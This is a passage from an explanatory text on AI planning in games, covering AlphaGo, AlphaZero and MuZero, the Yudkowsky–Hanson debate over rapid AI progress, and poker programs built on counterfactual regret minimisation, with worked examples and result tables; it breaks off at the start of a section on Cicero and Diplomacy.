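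Christiano had already conceded that chess is not the most relevant domain. Replying to a different critic, who thought neural networks had made the old comparisons irrelevant, he argued that several imperfect cases can together still be useful evidence. If doubling research effort doubles performance in a few unrelated fields, it is more likely to do so for neural networks, and if such returns are rare, forecasters should be more sceptical of anyone who assumes them. This argument needs evidence from fields that were not chosen for their tidy records. Grace's six domains are a start. In them, software contributed between half as much as hardware and the same amount, though AI Impacts has low confidence in that range. Go looks less orderly than chess. When Thompson and colleagues repeated their analysis for 104 Go results, a tenfold increase in compute again went with a gain of about 246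 points, but compute accounted for only 49% of the variation.

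## Go and learning by self-play, 2016 to 2019

Compute may explain less of the progress in Go than in chess, because changes of method mattered so much in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory. The rules are shorter than those of chess and let a program simulate the game just as exactly, but the design that won at chess never produced a strong Go program. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, beat one of the world's best players in 2016 with a different kind of search. By 2019 it had removed nearly everything specific to Go from the program and was applying the same method to chess, shogi and video games.

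### Why alpha-beta failed

One difficulty in Go is the number of legal moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give about 35 for a typical chess position and about 250 for a Go position. Even with the best move ordering, each extra half-move therefore multiplies the work of an alpha-beta search by about 16 in Go, compared with 6 in chess. At that rate, a search of eight half-moves covers about 3.9 billion positions in Go, compared with 1.5 million in chess.

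Faster computers might eventually have handled that computation, but evaluating positions was a harder problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. In Go, all stones are alike, and a group that looks secure may turn out to be doomed fifty moves later, which changes the value of everything around it. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), no scientist found successful hand-made rules for judging Go positions.

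Alpha-beta search also amplifies errors in evaluations. It uses minimax, which always takes the highest or lowest score, and when scores contain errors, the most extreme score is often the most mistaken. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain that minimax carries the largest errors to the top of the search tree, whereas averaging over many positions tends to cancel them.

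In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. In its original form, the program evaluates a position by averaging the results of many playouts, which are games finished from that position with quick, partly random moves for both sides. If Black wins 60 of 100 playouts, the position scores 0.6 for Black. The rules determine who won each playout, so nobody has to write an evaluation formula. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has visited and runs more playouts from the branches that have done well. Programs of this type reached strong amateur level at Go. Silver and colleagues note that the technique also led to advances in scheduling, constraint satisfaction and automated planning, so the method was already in use outside games before DeepMind adopted it.

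### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few of the 250. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to rely only on playouts.

The policy network first learned from 30 million positions in games between people on an online server, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. Without any search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. When DeepMind trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised results, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same winner. DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million positions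 from self-play, each from a different game.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by 5 games to 0, while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1.

### How the search chooses what to explore

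The method is easiest to follow in AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October of that year. It has one network, which takes a position and returns both a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). It learned without any human games, and its search does no playouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a search of 1,600 simulations for each move during training. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every position s it takes the move a with the highest total of

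Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. P is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, ΣN is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network considered likely but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the move.

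Suppose a position has three moves, the search has made 16 visits, and c is 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the bonus for move A is 0.5 × 4/11 = 0.18.

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The search tries C, although C has the worst average so far, because a single visit is weak evidence of its value. The simulation continues down the tree until it reaches a position new to the search, which the network evaluates. If the value is −0.30, C now has two visits and an average of (0.10 − 0.30)/2 = −0.10, and its total falls to about 0.17. The next simulation goes to A. When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits.

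This is still search in Shannon's sense, but it distributes effort across moves far more unevenly than alpha-beta does. A move that looks bad may get two of 1,600 visits, while the search follows the main line dozens of moves deep.

### Training on its own searches

After a search, the visit counts usually make a better guide to good moves than the network's first guesses did. AlphaGo Zero's training exploits this difference. For each position in a self-play game, the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a measure of its error:

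loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's value v with the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the visit shares. The last term, scaled by a small constant k, penalises the network's adjustable numbers θ for being large, which discourages memorising.

Suppose the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and valued the position at 0.2. After a full search the visit shares are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the second is 0.84. If training made the probabilities equal to the visit shares, the second term would fall to its minimum, 0.69. The next search would then start from better probabilities and produce better visit shares, which become the next targets. Starting from random moves, the program can improve a great deal this way without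 a teacher, provided that the rules determine who won.

### Ratings with and without search

AlphaGo Zero passed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This one won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move:

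| Program | Best-known result | Hardware during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, 2015 | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against professionals, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | | | 3,055 |

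TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. The ratings hold only within a small pool, mostly DeepMind's own programs.

The bottom row is the most informative about planning. When AlphaGo Zero plays the move its network rates highest, without looking ahead, its rating drops by 2,130 points. Taken literally, the Elo formula gives the network alone about one win in 200,000 games against the full program. Looking ahead during play therefore raises the program from professional strength to far beyond it.

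But even without looking ahead, the network alone is only 89 points behind the program that beat Fan Hui, an expected score of about 37% against it. That skill also comes from search, because the network learned during training to predict the results of searches. The full program's strength therefore can't be divided into one share from search and another from the network. Strong play in a familiar kind of position can be the stored result of past planning, so a game result alone cannot show how much planning happens during the game.

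Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from the residual network, a design from image recognition that added over 600 Elo points in a direct comparison with the older design. Combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The residual network was a general technique applied to Go, whereas AI's pioneers had hoped that work on chess would produce techniques useful elsewhere in AI.

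Training on human games limited playing strength in the long run. DeepMind trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to imitate strong human players. This network predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero ever did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn them early. A program that learns so differently from people may have gaps where they would not expect them, and from 2022 researchers found some in other Go engines.

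### From Go to chess and shogi

In December 2017 DeepMind applied nearly the same algorithm to three games under the name AlphaZero. The team removed the tricks that relied on Go's symmetry, since a Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing anything and a chess board can't. It allowed for draws, and it kept the same settings for all three games, apart from scaling the random noise that encourages exploration to the usual number of legal moves. Silver and colleagues report these training runs, each of which used 5,000 TPUs to play games and 64 newer ones to train the network:

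| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play the 44 million games AlphaZero played in training. Newspapers emphasized that AlphaZero passed Stockfish's rating after four of its nine hours of training, but that speed depended on thousands of chips that few other groups had. Daylen Yang, a Stockfish contributor, made the same point about the chips to Scientific American, in *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*.

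In chess, AlphaZero's margin was smaller than the excitement suggested. Its score of 64% is equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points. In a longer match DeepMind published a year later, it won 155 games out of 1,000, lost six and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 points. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so nobody can say the contest was equal, and frequent draws compress the scale. Still, the lead was equivalent to about a year or two of normal progress for chess engines. In Go, DeepMind's programs gained 2,041 points between October 2015 and October 2017, while the top rating on the Swedish chess list took 36 years to rise slightly less. Anyone using games as evidence of trends would therefore get opposite impressions of the same method from chess and Go.

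AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selectivity arguably more "human-like" and connect it with Shannon. It partly vindicates the pioneers, who expected a strong program to pick out a few promising moves. But at a minute per move, AlphaZero still examined nearly five million positions, far more than any human player could. Selectivity also proved unnecessary, since Stockfish later became much stronger by adding a small neural network to its alpha-beta search.

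### What carried over

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. The evidence that the method transfers is unusually clean, because one algorithm, with almost no adjustment, worked in three games for which specialists had spent decades developing separate programs.

AlphaZero's trained networks did not transfer between games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random numbers every time. The chess network could not play Go because its input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 and its output covers 4,672 possible chess moves, while the Go network takes 17 grids of 19 by 19 and chooses among 362 moves. The program that learned shogi could use nothing that AlphaZero had learned in 44 million games of chess, whereas people who move from chess to shogi do carry over some of what they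 learned.

The algorithm also depended on exact rules, a short list of moves, an undisputed result and unlimited practice at no risk, which are largely what separate chess from preparing a town for a flood. The rules had to be fast to apply as well, because the search used them thousands of times for each move, and the network had to be able to give every possible move a probability. The players' interests in these games are exactly opposed, so a single program can act as both sides.

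### MuZero: learning the simulator

The most restrictive of these conditions was the exact simulator, and DeepMind removed it in 2019. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, searches in much the same way as AlphaZero but has to learn what its actions lead to. Its network has three parts:

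- h turns what the program has observed, such as the board or the last 32 screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To consider a line of three moves, the search applies h once and g three times, then uses f to estimate how good the outcome is. It does this without access to the resulting board. DeepMind trained the parts together on five-step sequences, so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities matched what happened or the results of later searches. The hidden state only has to contain what matters for choosing well, so it need not resemble the real position. Any planner outside a game would also need to leave out irrelevant detail.

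MuZero still gets the list of legal moves in the current position from the environment. Deeper in its search, it learns to do without such a list or a signal that the game has ended. It slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. Self-play for each board game ran on 1,000 TPUs.

DeepMind also trained MuZero, without giving it the rules, on 57 Atari video games, which have one player and award points during play. Researchers score a program's gain over random play as a percentage of a human tester's gain. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, which learned without planning. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. The method therefore transferred well beyond board games, although DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game.

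MuZero scored zero on both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, where the human tester scored 4,753 and 6,464. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must take a long series of correct actions before earning any points. A person can see a key and a door and form a plan, but MuZero learns from rewards, so it has nothing to learn from if random exploration never reaches one. Its superhuman search did not help it in these games, which come closer than Go to what people ordinarily mean by planning ahead.

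Search also helped much less in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it had up to 100 times as long to think as in training, and its learned model worked as well as the real rules. In Atari, extra search helped slightly up to about 100 simulations and then stopped helping, and MuZero played well even when it followed its policy without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model of the Atari games was less accurate. Many of these games may also reward quick reactions more than foresight. Either way, search gave a large benefit in a game that is exact and small enough to model perfectly. If model error is the cause, a planner in a messier setting would probably gain less from thinking longer until its model improved.

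Search helped MuZero during training. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a version that learned without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

MuZero kept several of the old restrictions. Its model predicts a single outcome for each action, so it can't represent chance, and DeepMind left games with hidden information, such as poker, outside its scope. The actions still come from a short fixed list, with at most 18 in Atari, and someone still has to supply the score. The main Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A more data-efficient version used 200 million, or about 39 days, but even that much experience is impossible to get for something that happens once in a generation.

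DeepMind always presented the games as a step towards other problems. On AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo was a sign that the techniques for tackling real scientific problems now existed. Hassabis runs the company, so the claim needs evidence from outside games. The obvious candidates are AlphaTensor and AlphaProof, later DeepMind systems for mathematics.

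### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Within days of its announcement, AlphaGo Zero became evidence in an older dispute about general AI. Since 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI system might become far more capable than the rest of the world in weeks or even hours, which they called "foom". Hanson expected progress to be spread across many firms that trade specialised parts and accumulated knowledge, as in the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could outweigh those parts and that knowledge.

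Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new program favoured his side of the debate. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, yet it was stronger than its predecessors. It was also simpler, and it came from a single laboratory, with no market of suppliers for Go components. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to playing far beyond professional level, without any system improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo is not a general AI, and that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

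Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people. Sorting algorithms order lists better than any clerk, and linear regression finds patterns that nobody could find by eye. Such tools have existed for decades without producing broad ability, because most real problems need complicated combinations of them, and most of the effort goes into managing that complexity. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more good tool, which would support Yudkowsky's view only if a few more like it could do nearly everything. Finding one more tool is little evidence of that. Hanson added that a discovery looks like evidence of faster progress on the day it happens, but the many days without one are evidence of slower progress, and the two may cancel out over the whole record.

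The best answer to Yudkowsky is that human knowledge was unusually easy to discard in Go. A program can use the rules to generate unlimited, perfectly accurate experience, and so rediscover in three days what people knew. It could not rediscover medicine that way, because medical facts have to be learned by studying patients. Yudkowsky foresaw this objection and answered that people had also had the full rules of Go and still needed centuries. He asked those relying on the objection to state it openly as an assumption, so that others could watch for evidence against it. That is a fair request, but it does not make Go representative of other fields. In chess, the same algorithm gained 50 to 100 points over a mature rival, which suggests that part of the jump in Go came from the weakness of earlier Go programs and part from a large company's spending.

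Hanson's critics had a good answer too, because earlier Go programs were just the sort of complicated combination he described. They used handmade patterns, playout rules and separate networks, and AlphaGo Zero replaced these with one tool. The same kind of network had recently transformed image recognition and Atari play, so this was perhaps the third or fourth such replacement. One commenter suggested that long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would favour Yudkowsky, and Hanson agreed that this was the relevant kind of evidence.

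Rereading Yudkowsky's 2017 post some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. These models combined a simple standard design with a great deal of compute, and they beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task. By the test that Hanson accepted, this supports Yudkowsky. Hanson had also estimated in 2017 that, at past rates, AI with the breadth of the whole economy might take centuries. That estimate looks much too long now that one network can write software, prove theorems and play chess.

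Hanson's view of the role of human knowledge has held up better, though. Language models get their breadth from a huge amount of human writing, while AlphaGo Zero learned without human data. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of predictions from the original debate, also credits Hanson with expecting AI designs to converge on a standard, improvements to spread easily between projects, and compute to matter more than Yudkowsky thought. It credits Yudkowsky with predicting the failure of Cyc, a huge handmade database of facts that Hanson considered promising. The review gives Hanson a slight overall lead, but it covers many claims besides those about AlphaGo Zero and leaves open whether a later system might still quickly pull ahead of the rest.

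AI's breadth came from learning to predict text, a different simple tool from AlphaGo Zero's recipe. This supports Hanson's suspicion that the Go program was far from the last tool needed, but also Yudkowsky's belief that one general design could replace many special ones. As evidence of a trend, AlphaGo Zero correctly indicated how far a simple network could go with enough compute, but it was misleading about where the knowledge would come from.

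## Poker and planning with hidden information, 2015 to 2022

AlphaZero and MuZero need every player to see the whole position, so neither could play poker. The same limit matters outside card games, because each side in a negotiation or a price war knows things the other does not. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) recounts a conversation in which John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, said that real life "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Poker researchers developed a different kind of planning for situations with hidden information. It spread to other games, and its designers expected it to spread to business, security and medicine.

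### What a hidden card does to search

Kuhn poker is a toy game small enough to show the difficulty. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets a second chip. If player 2 folds, player 2 loses 1 chip. If player 2 calls the bet, the higher card wins, so player 2 gains 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king.

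The value of calling depends on how often player 1 bluffs. If player 1 bets with every king and with a share b of jacks, a call is worth (2b − 2)/(1 + b) on average. That is 0 if player 1 always bluffs with a jack, and −2 if player 1 never does. At b = 1/3 it is −1, the same as folding, so player 2 can't gain by choosing one over the other. The cards and the bet are the same in each case, but the value of calling changes with how player 1 plays a jack, which player 1 may not be holding. A chess position, by contrast, has the same value however the players reached it.

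An ordinary search does not represent this information. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player picks scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move has an average payoff of zero, so a program that looks one move ahead and assumes such an opponent has no basis for mixing its moves in those proportions. It could play rock every time, and the opponent would then switch to paper.

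The 40–40–20 mixture is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats. Poker programs aim for this safety. Their designers measure how far a strategy falls short by its exploitability, which is how much more, on average, an opponent who knew the strategy could win against it than against equilibrium play.

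### Learning from regret

Nearly all the strong poker programs find their strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which dates from 2007. The program plays against itself and keeps a running total, for each available move, of how much better that move would have done than the strategy it was using. It then plays each move in proportion to its positive total:

R(a) = sum over past rounds of [v(a) − average value of the strategy]

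p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / sum of all the positive totals

Here v(a) is the value of move a against the opponent's current strategy. If no total is positive, the program chooses at random. In the doubled-scissors game both players begin at random and, because the game is symmetrical, make the same updates:

| Round | Strategy: rock, paper, scissors | Value of each move | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
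| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 1/3, 2/3, −2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | −2/3, 1/3, 2/3 | −1/3, 1, −4/3 |

In round 1 rock does best, because a random opponent plays scissors a third of the time and rock then wins double. Both players switch to rock, which makes paper more attractive, and after round 3 they play only paper. The current strategy keeps swinging, but the average over the rounds is much steadier. After three rounds it is 56% rock, 33% paper and 11% scissors, and it converges on 40%, 40% and 20%. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

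Poker has many decisions in a row, so the program keeps separate totals for every combination of private cards and betting that a player could face. It weights each value by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation. The values are called "counterfactual" because this weighting leaves out the player's own choices. In the first round of Kuhn poker, each deal has a probability of 1/6 and player 1 bets half the time with any card. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, the cases where player 1 has a jack and a king each weigh 1/12. Calling scores 2/12 − 2/12 = 0 and folding scores −2/12. Player 2 starts by calling and folding equally often, which scores −1/12, so calling gains 1/12 of regret and folding loses as much. In the next round player 2 always calls with the queen, so bluffing with a jack loses more and player 1 starts to bluff less.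 Through these adjustments, the program learns to bluff at a sensible rate without anyone programming it to.

### Four programs and their results

Researchers measure poker winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A professional hopes to win about 50 mbb per hand from a weaker opponent, and a player who folds every hand of a two-player game loses 750 mbb per hand. All four programs below played Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and all players share up to five public cards.

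| Program | Game | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb) | Uncertainty | Computing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015 | Two players, fixed bets | Website visitors | 3.56 million | 170 | ±5 (95% interval) | 900 core-years |
| DeepStack, 2016 | Two players, no limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 | ±40 (95% interval) | Over 175 core-years and half a GPU-year |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two players, no limit | 4 leading specialists | 120,000 | 147 | P = 0.0002 | About 2,900 core-years, including experiments and play |
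| Pluribus, 2019 | Six players, no limit | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | P = 0.028 | 1.4 core-years |

Cepheus, from the University of Alberta, ran an improved form of CFR over an entire game with 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. Its exploitability of 0.986 mbb is more important than its matches against visitors. Bowling and colleagues declared the game essentially solved because even someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, could not reliably show from the results that its strategy was imperfect.

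Cepheus also gave researchers a nearly perfect opponent for testing older programs. Alberta's 2009 competition entry lost 19 mbb to it, slightly less than the 23 mbb lost by the 2008 entry. But the 2009 entry was much more exploitable, at 441 mbb compared with 267 mbb. An Elo rating would have recorded the change between the two entries as progress. Match results can mislead as evidence of a trend because they can improve while a program's worst weakness grows.

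Without a limit on bets, the two-player game has about 10^160 decision points, far too many to solve this way. Earlier programs instead solved a smaller version that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a simple procedure for finding weaknesses could win 4,020 mbb from Slumbot, a leading program of 2016. Slumbot would have lost less than a fifth as much by folding every hand.

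DeepStack, by the same team, brought back something like Shannon's combination of search and evaluation. At each decision it runs CFR on the next part of the hand up to a depth limit, where a neural network supplies the values. The network takes in the public cards, the size of the pot and the probability that each player holds each possible hand. It returns a value for every hand, which is how it handles the problem with the queen in Kuhn poker. The team trained the network on 11 million randomly generated situations. DeepStack took about three seconds per action on one graphics card. The procedure that had exposed Slumbot's weaknesses lost to DeepStack.

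DeepStack won by a very large margin, but its opponents varied in strength and commitment. Only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands the team requested, and only the top three earned prizes. Against the best finisher, DeepStack won by 70 mbb, give or take 119. Brown and Sandholm add in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game. Their own program, Libratus, played four specialists over 20 days, with $200,000 in prize money, and finished about $1.7 million in chips ahead.

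Libratus first computed a rough plan for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint. It then computed a finer strategy for the later betting rounds as each hand reached them. Every night it identified bet sizes that the professionals favoured and the blueprint handled badly, and computed proper responses to up to three of them. It was not designed to exploit the opponents' mistakes, because departing from equilibrium to exploit one player can make a program predictable.

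Pluribus extended the approach to six players, but the statistical evidence is weaker. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was ahead. The more common two-tailed test would double the P value to 0.056, just above the usual 5% threshold. A second experiment adds support. Two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 mbb on average (P = 0.014).

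Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus*, a short account of the program's construction, that its blueprint took about 6 million core-hours. The Pluribus blueprint took 12,400 core-hours, or about $144 of rented computing. The ratio is nearly 500, but it is not an exact measure of algorithmic progress because the games and the level of detail differ. Still, Libratus's computing requirements would have been a poor guide to those of Pluribus, the next milestone, two years later.

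### The value of thinking during the hand

Libratus's designers measured how much search during play contributes by testing versions with and without it against Baby Tartanian8, the computer champion of 2016. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb (±15). With its least likely actions removed, it won by 18. With full search during play, Libratus won by 63 (±28). Search therefore added about 70 mbb over the plain blueprint, more than professionals consider a sizeable edge.

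The gains were larger against a worst-case opponent. In a small test game, the opponent could make a bet missing from the program's plan. When the program treated that bet as the nearest one in its plan, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb (thousandths of a big blind). Searching for a new response reduced this to 119 mbb. AlphaGo Zero depended on search in a similar way in Go, and developers later used a similar trade-off between training and thinking time in reasoning models, which think longer before answering.

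Search could also make a strategy much easier to exploit. A simple version assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, then looked for the best continuation. This reduced exploitability from 91 mbb to 6 in one small game but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. A safer version, which made sure that no opposing hand gained much from the new plan, reduced exploitability in every game tested. In chess, looking further ahead seldom hurts because the search starts from a known position. In poker, the starting point included a guess about the other player's strategy, and planning more carefully from a wrong guess produced a worse plan. People planning around the reactions of others run the same risk, so this may be the poker result most relevant to open-ended planning.

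### Joining poker to self-play learning

Facebook's ReBeL combined AlphaZero's way of learning with the methods of the poker programs, but changed what counts as a position. Brown and colleagues explain the change with a game in which each player gets one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise. In a version they imagine, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the card the player really holds. Everyone can use that action to update the probability that each player holds each card.

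This modified game is strategically the same as the original, but nothing in it is secret. Each position consists of the public events so far plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. An AlphaZero-like program can learn to evaluate these positions and search among them. ReBeL did this by playing itself, with CFR as its search method. It used up to 128 machines with eight graphics chips each. In games without hidden information, ReBeL reduces to something close to AlphaZero.

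ReBeL beat Dong Kim, the most successful of Libratus's four human opponents, by an average of 165 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. It used far less poker knowledge than earlier programs, though its designers still chose which bet sizes it considered. It is unclear whether ReBeL was stronger than Libratus. It beat Kim by more than Libratus had (29 mbb, standard error 78), but it beat the poker program Baby Tartanian8 by only 9 mbb, compared with 63 for Libratus. The disadvantage of ReBeL's generality is clearer in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. In a small version with two three-sided dice per player, ReBeL's exploitability was up to 0.017, compared with 0.002 when CFR solved the whole game.

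Student of Games, from DeepMind and its collaborators, went furthest. One algorithm learned chess, Go, two-player no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose location they see only now and then. Its search grows a tree towards promising positions, as AlphaZero's does, but updates the strategies in it with CFR. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, report these results against specialists:

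| Game | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland Yard | PimBot, the best earlier program | Won 55% of games |
| Poker | Slumbot, 2019 version | Won by 7 ± 3 mbb over 3.1 million hands |
| Chess | AlphaZero | Weaker, though ahead of Stockfish 8 at one second per move |
| Go | AlphaZero | Won 2 games of 400 |

Two wins in 400 imply a gap of roughly 920 Elo points. Schmid and colleagues put Student of Games at the level of a top amateur in Go, or possibly a professional, and suspect that CFR is a less efficient search method when nothing is hidden. In poker, ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45 mbb, though possibly not the same version that Student of Games played. Student of Games is broader evidence than AlphaZero that the method transfers, because it covers two kinds of game that had needed different theories. However, the team trained the system separately for each game, so the trained system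 itself did not transfer.

### Did it leave the card table?

The designers of these programs proposed uses well beyond poker. In the Libratus paper, Brown and Sandholm list possible applications in business strategy, negotiation, pricing, finance, cybersecurity and the military, and describe their techniques as "largely domain independent". Brown and colleagues name auctions and self-driving cars among possible uses for ReBeL. After Pluribus, Sandholm said that beating five players opened the way to "a wide variety of real-world problems", according to Carnegie Mellon University.

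Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* reports that Sandholm founded two companies with exclusive licences to strategic reasoning technology from his university group. Strategic Machine applies it to poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot applies it to defence and intelligence. The licences show that people expected the method to be useful, but not how well it performed. No public evidence about either company's work is comparable to the 120,000 hands that Libratus played under observation.

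Airports, air marshals and coast guards have used game theory to randomise their checks and patrols, but these systems did not develop from the poker programs. Bowling and colleagues mention them when discussing the value of solving poker, but the book they cite appeared in 2011, before any of the four programs. CFR itself was used more directly in research on making robust decisions without an adversary, which Bowling and colleagues describe as having potential for medical decision support.

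CFR is "domain independent" only in the narrow sense that it works on any finite game somebody can write down. In other settings, writing down the game is most of the difficulty. To calculate regret, the program has to replay a hand with a different bet and find out exactly what would have followed, but a company that has raised its prices can't rerun the quarter at the old ones. The program also needs to be given the payoffs. Chips are the payoffs in poker, but in a negotiation, each side is often mainly trying to discover what the other wants.

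The computer must also be able to list everything the hidden information could be. A hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible pairs of cards, and a computer can assign a probability to each, but it can't list all of a rival firm's possible secrets. Brown and colleagues concede that ReBeL can't cope even with Recon Chess, a form of chess with hidden moves, because the players share too little knowledge and the possibilities become too numerous.

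The guarantee of safety holds only for two players with exactly opposed interests. Brown and Sandholm show why it fails with more players, using a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller computes a different one, they end up unevenly spaced even though each followed a correct solution. To avoid this, they would need to talk or share a convention. Pluribus won at six-player poker without any guarantee, which is encouraging, but the game is an easy test because its rules forbid players to team up. Business partners, or neighbouring towns preparing for a flood, need to coordinate and can both gain from it.

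### Cicero

Diplomacy tests this missing part. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their orders simultaneously. No player can get far without allies, but promises aren't binding. Schmid and colleagues note that an earlier program, DORA, reached human level without human data only in a two-player version. This is consistent with the lemonade problem, since a program trained only against itself may learn conventions that human allies don't share.

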